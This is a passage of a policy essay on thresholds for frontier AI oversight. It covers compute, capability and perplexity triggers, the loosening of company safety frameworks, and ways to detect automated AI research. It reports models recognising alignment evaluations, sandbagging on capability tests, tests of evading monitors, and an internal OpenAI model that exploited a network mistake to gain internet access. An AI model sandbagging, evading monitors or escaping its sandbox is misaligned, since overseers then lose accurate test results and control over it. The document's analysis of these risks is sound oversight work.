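OpenAI's test uses a fixed baseline of 2021. For its CB-2 threshold, Anthropic similarly suggests comparing the new model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

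But Anthropic and OpenAI both still allow the baseline to shift with their competitors' releases. Anthropic's policy lets it justify a release partly on the grounds that other companies' models already pose similar risks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several companies reason this way, each can point to another whose model is nearly as dangerous. OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic must publish its comparison with competitors. If that comparison plays a major role, the risk report needs approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

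### When must a developer test again?

All three companies began with a numerical rule for retesting and later replaced it with one that relies more on judgement.

| Developer | First rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | February 2026 onwards: a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis of any "significantly more capable" model |
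| OpenAI | December 2023: at least whenever effective compute more than doubles | April 2025: every frontier model before public release, but an incremental update only if its capabilities rise unexpectedly |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: after every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | February 2025: "regularly", and when a model may be an exceptional advance |

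The old compute rules were cumulative, so enough improvements, however small, would add up to a fourfold rise and force a new test. OpenAI's later wording put the continuity argument into practice by allowing a developer to release a long series of updates without full retesting, as long as each gain was about what the developer expected.

Anthropic's wording is better in principle because it compares a new model with every model whose risks the company has publicly analysed. If a series of small updates went without analysis, the gap between the newest model and the analysed ones would grow until it counted as significant. However, the system card that Anthropic publishes with a new model can count as an analysis, so the baseline may move forward with almost every release. The regular risk reports are a useful backstop because they cover all the company's public models, regardless of how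 much each has improved.

Anthropic had already extended the three-month interval to six months in October 2024, explaining that frequent deadlines had pushed its teams to run tests instead of improving them. The concern is reasonable because a hurried test can miss a dangerous ability. But six months now covers much more progress than it used to. The length of task that models could complete grew by about 80% in six months at the pace METR measured in early 2025, and would more than triple at the pace METR reported in November 2026.

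### Have the frameworks become looser?

Anthropic keeps a public record of its revisions, so readers can check whether they loosen or tighten the policy. The October 2024 version replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic also disclosed that it had recently finished a round of tests three days late. The delay was trivial, but the company responded partly by extending the deadline.

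In March 2025 Anthropic tightened the policy by adding a threshold for help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each future level of safeguards before its models reached the level below. On May 14, it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees who might steal a model. Eight days later it applied that standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic argued that a biological attack was more likely to come from one of the many users who might get around the filters than from a stolen model. That may be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet shortly before the company needed to meet it.

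The largest change came in February 2026, with version 3.0 of the policy. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 separated the steps that Anthropic plans to take itself from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry and won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it would not honour, but said the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic applied the policy and how its rivals responded.

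In exchange for loosening Anthropic's promises to stop, the rewrite required much more disclosure, through regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review. The April 2026 revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand such a review and approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic agreed to disclose every redaction in its public reports, but it now promises to show the full versions to at least 200 employees rather than to all regular staff.

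In April 2025, OpenAI reduced its four risk levels to two, High and Critical. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, planning to handle it through other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that reasoning unconvincing. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. An outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do about a model at the Critical level. Sixteen months later, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level.

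SB 53 doesn't prevent a large developer from loosening its framework, but if the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### The EU's power to designate a model

The European Commission in effect applies a capability test when it designates models below the AI Act's compute threshold. It can place such a model in the systemic-risk class only if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the models the class is meant for. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

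An annex to the Act lists the criteria the Commission should consider. Some describe how the developer made the model, including the number of parameters, the training data and the compute. Others describe what the model can do, including its benchmark results, its autonomy, how easily it learns new tasks and which tools it can use. The rest cover the model's reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

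This lets the Commission deal with a model like DeepSeek-V3, which outperformed larger models even though its training compute was well below the threshold. But the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A dangerous skill that met this definition in 2026 might not meet it in 2028, even if it were still as dangerous, because the most advanced models had improved. A threshold that names a particular harm doesn't have this problem.

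### The case for measuring capability

Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes thresholds based on risk, compute and capability. The most direct approach would be to limit risk itself. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have decades of data and understand how aircraft fail, but AI regulators have no comparable record. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely connected to harm. Testers can already measure capability, and it is more closely connected to harm than compute is.

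A capability test can also detect improvements that a compute threshold tends to miss, such as those from distilling a small model from a large one, adding better tools, or letting a model run longer on each problem. Nobody has to decide how to count the compute behind these improvements. A huge model with no dangerous skills can pass the test and avoid further restrictions.

The Forum adds that capability alone doesn't determine how dangerous a model is, because the same skill can be more or less dangerous depending on who can use it. Triggers can also miss dangers from capabilities that a framework doesn't include. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that Anthropic leaves hacking out of the core dangers in its risk reports, although OpenAI tracks it. Even a perfect test of weapons knowledge would not identify a model that was dangerous mainly because it could break into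 computers.

### Why a test can give the wrong answer

By the time tests of a finished model produce results, the developer has paid for its training, someone could steal the weights, and employees may already be using the model. Developers can test unfinished versions during training, but later training may add skills that those versions lack. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model it uses only internally could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

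Tests can also understate what a model can do if testers don't try hard enough. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers. It thought the effect was probably small, but such omissions can have a large effect. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on 10% of attempts and a user can recognise a success. A tester who allows one attempt will usually see a failure, while a user who makes 20 independent attempts has about an 88% chance of at least one success.

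Capability tests also become less useful as models improve, because a test can't distinguish between models that all pass it. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research are now too easy to show differences between models. Testers then have to rely more on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached its research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

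Expert judgement is expensive, so samples are small. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique, examined Anthropic's finding that its Mythos 5.1 model did not cross the CB-2 threshold. The finding depended mostly on experts who thought the model's strategic judgement and ideas fell short. The critique estimates that there may have been fewer than ten of these experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. If one of those three had disagreed, a third of the expert judgements on chemical weapons would have gone the other way.

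The company that wants to release the model also runs most of these tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of self-checking in other industries. DuPont, for example, did not publish its results on PFOA. They want independent auditors to have access to confidential information, and describe four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the first. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

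Some outside checking has begun. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research, and prepared a second review to cover changes it expected the company to make before publication. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company, but it requires a full outside review only if a report both covers a model above the research threshold and leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for one. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes legislation that would cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies, and says Anthropic has already started working with such evaluators.

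Small updates are a problem for auditors too. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes the model or the software around it. They suggest that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. This would counter the continuity argument, because a developer could not keep relying on an old approval by calling each later change minor.

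Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Suspicion doesn't show that a model changed its behaviour, and an alignment evaluation measures what a model chooses to do rather than what it can do. In a capability test, the corresponding danger is sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. OpenAI is still developing ways to test for sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

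### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that avoids some of these problems. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is pretraining loss expressed on another scale. To measure the loss, the developer gives the model text that it has not seen before and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

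loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. If those figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability that the models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. That looks like a modest change for such a large difference in ability.

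Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to go below the first limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches a stated milestone. The proposal follows from his September warning, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

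Unlike most capability tests, loss is available before reinforcement learning begins, and it has no maximum score that models are about to reach. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called perplexity a natural measure to set limits on.

### Kaplan's reply

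Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but saw serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The table shows the figures for four OpenAI models, as given by The Rupture Brief and Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

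| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points because OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason after pretraining. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same pattern, with nearly equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a lower score, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

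OpenAI's curve supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz notes that it shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A regulator who watched only that curve would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in the period when reasoning models arrived.

Kaplan also warns that if developers could not lower the loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much progress would remain. Capability scores rose by about 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If the same were true of the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would slow progress by at most about half. The reduction could be smaller, because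 companies would concentrate on the methods the limit left open.

The companies' figures are also hard to compare because OpenAI measures loss on its own private code and Anthropic uses different data. Models divide text into tokens differently, which also changes the score. A developer might even raise its model's perplexity on purpose. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be very capable.

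According to Faisal, Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after all training, a test of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would cover much more of the danger, but it would also bring back the usual difficulties of capability tests, including models that recognise when they are being tested.

### What can a limit on a smooth curve justify?

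Loss falls gradually, and the curve doesn't show when a model becomes dangerous. We know that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 only because the company looked back. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A legislature therefore can't defend a limit of, say, 0.70 by claiming that models become able to help make weapons at that level.

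Pachocki's proposal depends only on the weaker claim that developers should not keep making models more capable if their ability to monitor those models has fallen behind. The exact number would still be arbitrary, but Holmes's answer in the Kentucky mortgage case also applies here.

A series of limits would also trigger checks more often when progress sped up, which a fixed calendar can't do. Suppose developers agreed to stop for a check every time the loss fell by 0.05. At the rate Cotra and Denain found for OpenAI from 2022 to early 2026, a check would have come about every two and a quarter years. At the rate since then, it would come about every four months. Limits fixed in advance would avoid the moving baseline, as a compute threshold does.

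A limit on loss can't justify leaving a model alone because it hasn't reached that limit, as the comparison between o3 and GPT-4.5 shows. Loss would work better as one trigger for stopping to test a model, alongside large gains after pretraining. The results of capability tests would then determine which safeguards the model needs. REACH uses tonnage and hazard in much the same way.

Someone would also have to check the numbers. Ivanov was able to run the same recent texts through all 19 models, adjusting for how each splits text into tokens, because anyone can download the models' weights. To check the leading closed models, an outside evaluator would need access inside the company. Kaplan proposes such evaluators, but The Rupture Brief found no mention of outside checks in OpenAI's two essays on the subject.

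## Which trigger would notice AI research being automated step by step?

AI companies now use AI for much of the work of building their next models. This could lead to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little or no human involvement. The continuity argument is most persuasive here, because programmers have always used software to write software and nobody has needed a licence for a better tool. This automation also happens inside companies, often well before a new model goes on sale, so a trigger that applies only to released products would take effect late.

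### From compilers to agents

A compiler translates code that people can read into instructions a chip can run. In 1962 Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a compiler for the programming language Lisp in Lisp itself, then used it to translate its own code. So software has helped build software for more than sixty years. But a compiler gains from this only once, because translating itself a second time produces the same program.

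Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages. Until 2023 people wrote the code. Then they copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 AI agents edited whole files. Agents now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. The last stage, "closing the loop", has no date. Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点* (2026) describes similar steps at other companies, noting that Google DeepMind used its AlphaEvolve system to improve chip design and AI training in 2025, and that OpenAI said in February 2026 that its GPT-5.3-Codex model had played an important part in its own creation.

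Each stage of automation resembles the one before, so tracking how much work is left for people is more useful than comparing stages. If AI does its share of a research project almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the human share determines how long the project takes. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work done by AI | Speed of the whole project |
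|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 70% | 3.3 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Raising the share of work done by AI from 70% to 80% makes the project 50% faster. Going from 80% to 90% transfers the same amount of work but doubles the speed. Real gains are smaller because experiments still need chips and time to run, but equal steps in automation can still have very different effects on speed.

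### Better tools and feedback loops

People who want special oversight of RSI argue that a feedback loop differs in kind from a better tool. Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop a generation of models, and AI cuts the time for the next generation by 20%, to 9.6 months. If the AI is only a better tool, every later generation also takes 9.6 months. In a feedback loop, each new model is a better researcher than the last, so each generation takes 20% less time than the one before. The second generation arrives on the same day in both cases, but the tenth arrives after about eight years with the tool and four and a half with the loop.

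A regulator who looked at only the first two generations of AI systems could not tell whether AI was serving as an ordinary research tool or had become part of a feedback loop in which each generation speeds up work on the next. The regulator would need several measurements against a fixed starting point to see whether the pace of research keeps rising.

The loop might also die out. Cutting the time by 20% means working 25% faster, but if each generation also needs 25% more work because the easy ideas have run out, the pace stays constant. A small difference from that balance determines whether the process speeds up or slows down, as with neutrons in a chain reaction. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss an economic model of whether such feedback could sustain itself. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that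 an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

### Can a law define it?

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that a law can define recursive self-improvement. He distinguishes between an AI system that makes one limited improvement and one that improves the process for making further improvements. He then asks where ordinary practice falls, such as when a coding agent improves the software used for training, or when it also runs the experiments and picks the best results. He is not sure what a ban would prohibit without an enforceable definition.

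In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. An automated research system needs some signal, such as a test score, to replace a person's judgement of what counts as better. A signal that works for one part of the system may be useless for another. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished conference submissions, and the scientists who wrote the submissions graded the results. The agents could build and run experiments, but they did badly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and abandoning failed approaches.

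Agents have done much better when given a score to improve. Anthropic had its agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Together, the two experiments suggest that agents mainly lack judgement about what to work on.

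How much that matters depends on how AI research advances. Anthropic argues that big new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a system that can take these ordinary steps by itself could produce much of the progress, which makes continuity a reason for special oversight.

RSI is hard to define, but that is a stronger objection to a ban than to lighter duties. Lorica's examples fall between two clear cases. A compiler is not RSI, but a model that chose its own research questions, ran the experiments and trained its successor without anyone reviewing the work would be. Having to file a report would do little harm to a company near the line, but making its research a crime could do a great deal. Lorica himself supports requiring companies to monitor their agents and report serious incidents with internal models.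 He also finds it more practical, at least in principle, to require them to evaluate a model before using it to develop the next one.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity rather than quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without it, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

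Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that researchers who produce eight times as much code as before are more than twice as productive, even if coding is only part of their job. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with its conclusion.

Anthropic also has some evidence about judgement. It took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone off course and had its models propose a next step. Its best model proposed a better step than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. The test favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the human choice could have been better. A copy of Claude also judged the proposals.

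Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, cites an OpenAI employee who said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, although people still directed the experiments.

### METR's assessment

The best outside evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

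They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends on how one analyses the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

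METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it by roughly 80%. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, and the estimate is less informative about messier work because most of the tasks had clear answers.

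Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say where its conclusions depended on redacted material, but it said that much of that material had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio says Anthropic commissioned the report. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

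Public data alone would have given a weaker warning. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate for Anthropic rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 after METR added more of the company's unreleased models. Someone who looked only at released models could have seen steady progress with a single jump at the launch of Mythos.

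### A threshold at twice the pace

The study also showed how hard it is for a company to judge when it has crossed its own threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times, and it considered it plausible that it had already passed two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

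The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in use that July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Saying the figure was below two may have been accurate, but "roughly two, and possibly more" would have been more informative.

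Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, had a similar problem. In its review, METR said the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. The report had also relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low at the time, but partly because of evidence that appeared after the report.

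Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The researchers were split on regulatory "red lines", but almost all favoured more transparency. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at companies. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for their own use. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

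### Four triggers and five tests

The table compares four kinds of trigger by how well they would detect the gradual automation of AI research.

| Test | Training compute | Capability | Firm size or research spending | Direct measures of automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it act before harm? | Yes, before training starts | Only once there is a model to test | Yes, before any particular model exists | Yes, if companies measure often enough |
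| Can outsiders check it? | Partly, through cloud providers or audits | Only with access to the model | Mostly, from audited accounts | Only from inside the company |
| Can a company avoid it? | Yes, by training more efficiently | Yes, by testing too weakly | With difficulty, by splitting up its business | Yes, by relabelling work or keeping token human approval |
| Does it go stale? | Quickly | The tests do, as models master them | Slowly | Shares do as they near 100%, but pace need not |
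| Does it detect accumulated change? | Within one model, not across a company | Yes, if the threshold is fixed | It adds up all research, but not how much AI does | Yes, if the baseline is fixed |

A compute threshold is the worst trigger for detecting the gradual automation of AI research. Automated research may produce better algorithms, which let a company train a stronger model with less compute. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks such efficiency gains make up a very large part of the acceleration. The more successful the automation, the less likely a compute threshold is to catch the resulting models.

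Firm-based triggers suit this case better because automation affects all of a company's research. Suppose a company does forty training runs in a year, each of 5 × 10^25 operations. No single run reaches California's threshold of 10^26 operations, but together they total twenty times that amount. At $140 million per 10^26 operations, they would cost about $2.8 billion. A trigger based on yearly spending would easily cover the company, and large companies already have their accounts audited.

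Whether a trigger based on company size would detect automation depends on how size is measured. Revenue misses a well-funded company that sells nothing because it keeps its models for its own research. The number of employees is worse, since it can fall as automation increases. Anthropic can imagine organisations of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or more. Research spending, including the cost of computing, avoids both problems, but it doesn't distinguish a company that spends $5 billion mostly on human researchers from one that spends it mostly on running AI researchers. A regulator could learn more by asking how much goes on salaries and how much on computing, though that ratio also changes when chips get cheaper.

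A capability test can measure agents' research skill before a company relies on it. However, an automatically scored test may give high scores for what agents already do well without measuring the judgement they still lack.

Direct measures track the automation of research most closely, but some are much better than others. The share of code written by AI is easy to understand, but it is already of limited use because it can't exceed 100% and companies can argue about who wrote a line that an engineer edited. Amdahl's law is a reason to measure what people still do, such as the hours they spend on each experiment or the proportion of changes they really review. The pace of progress compared with a fixed year is more useful still because it has no maximum, but it is also the hardest to measure, as METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows.

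Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Measuring oversight is useful because a company could automate most of its research and still check it carefully. According to CSET, public evidence on research automation depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

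### Where people have proposed to draw the line

Under OpenAI's own framework, as quoted in *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist. It also reaches that level if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keep that up for several months.

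The comparison with 2024 gives OpenAI's threshold a fixed baseline, but the waiting period is a weakness. If each generation took four weeks, the company could go through four of them in under four months before the second criterion clearly applied. According to the critique, OpenAI also doesn't define a generation or say how many months are "several".

It suggests that developers stop when an independent body finds that a model has a METR time horizon of two months, or about 330 hours of full-time work. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from the 27 hours METR reported in November 2026, it would reach that level around the end of 2027. This threshold is clearer than OpenAI's, but METR already has trouble measuring much shorter horizons, and a horizon on software tasks may not reflect research judgement.

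The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is working on thresholds for outside bodies as well as companies. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to identify risk thresholds that people can act on, and to develop ways to monitor systems that modify their own behaviour and to escalate concerns about them. It says there is broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what kind. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Focusing on configurations is useful because the same model poses different risks if it suggests code to an engineer than if it can start training runs by itself.

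IFP proposes to link a threshold to a shift in resources. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the American government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI research. IFP thought the request too vague and suggested an "if-then" version:

1. Analysts specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them.
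2. If a company exceeds a threshold, the government gives it incentives to move staff and computing away from that research.
3. The company uses them instead to spread existing AI more widely, to make automated research safer, or to help society withstand the effects.

Progress under this plan could still be much faster than today's. People who disagree about the future can also agree on the plan, because someone who expects no dangerous acceleration should expect the threshold never to be reached. IFP wants any measures taken soon to impose little burden if the fears prove wrong and to avoid penalising the more cautious companies. But it has not set the thresholds, which is the hardest part, and for now it mostly recommends gathering more information and preparing.

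A scheme reported by Huxiu avoids relying on one line. It has five levels, with duties that rise as people do less:

| What the AI does | Proposed duty |
|---|---|
| Gives ordinary help with research | None beyond existing law |
| Automatically improves a system towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation and stored logs |
| Proposes hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Limits on resources, and outside tests |
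| Carries out most of the research process | A special licence and continuous audits |
| Improves itself fully, in repeated cycles | No unsupervised development, and joint international evaluation |

Graduated duties reduce the benefit of staying just below any one line, as Oklahoma's mortgage tax did. The scheme also keeps one system from controlling the whole loop by having different systems carry out different parts of the evaluation and requiring people to approve every major change before use. It would still be hard to decide whether a coding agent belongs at the second or third level, but a mistake there would make a company undergo some outside tests rather than lose its right to do research.

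Some politicians favour a simpler rule. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. The bill would carry criminal penalties, which makes Lorica's demand for a precise definition harder to dismiss.

### California's proposed cap

Governor Newsom's November 2026 recommendations would let California cap the development and use of RSI. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) describes RSI as a scenario where a model can design its own successor without human input, and gives no numerical limit. The plan builds on separate California laws on independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, so the state would have some outside help with checking. Newsroom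 America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

If legislators adopt the phrase "without human input" literally, they will leave a large gap. A company could have AI do 99% of the research and keep one employee to approve each training run. That approval would count as human input even if the employee had no time to understand the plan, so the threshold would apply only after nearly all the acceleration had happened. A better definition would depend on whether people who understood a change had a real chance to reject it, and whether the company can show that they sometimes did.

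A cap must also be tied to something measurable. The state could limit how much computing a company lets AI agents use for research without human review, or require a pause when the pace of progress reaches a set multiple of an earlier year's. Computing use is easier to verify from logs, but the pace of progress is more closely related to the danger. Leaving the choice to officials would help the law keep up with the technology, but it would also let them hesitate, as bank supervisors did with Silicon Valley Bank.

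### A combined design

No single trigger passes all five tests, but some of their weaknesses are in different places. A law could use one kind of trigger to choose which companies to examine and another to decide what they must do, much as REACH uses tonnage and hazard. One version would work like this:

1. A company comes under the law if it trains a model with more than 10^25 operations or spends more than a set amount a year on AI research, including computing.
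2. Twice a year, it reports how much research its AI systems perform, how much of that work people review, and how fast its models are improving compared with a fixed year.
3. Outside evaluators check the figures from inside the company and test its strongest models, including unreleased ones.
4. The results decide the company's duties, which might begin with secure logs and rise to a pause until it has better safeguards.

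The first step selects companies by compute or spending, so a company that trains efficiently enough to stay below the compute threshold would still qualify through its spending, and a new company with one enormous model would qualify through compute. Selected companies would face only reporting and tests.

Because the second step measures change from a fixed year, it counts the combined effect of small speedups. If every new model makes research 10% faster, research will be more than twice as fast by the eighth model as it was originally, and the law could require a full review at that point.

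The tests should also come before a company uses a model in its own research, because testing only at public release could be too late. In September 2026, according to Lorica, an internal OpenAI model exploited a mistake in the company's network settings to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused some training while it improved its safeguards. Lorica is less persuaded by proposals to release a model publicly for three to nine months before using it internally, since ordinary use may not reveal what the model would do with a laboratory's research tools.

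### Objections to the combined design

Lorica prefers to govern particular applications of AI with existing law, and doubts that government agencies can hire enough people who understand these systems. Private evaluators could fill the gap, but they might become too lenient with the companies that pay them. Before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and those agencies gave top ratings to many doubtful mortgage securities. Funding evaluators through a levy on all covered companies, and having a public body choose them, would reduce that conflict of interest but not remove it.

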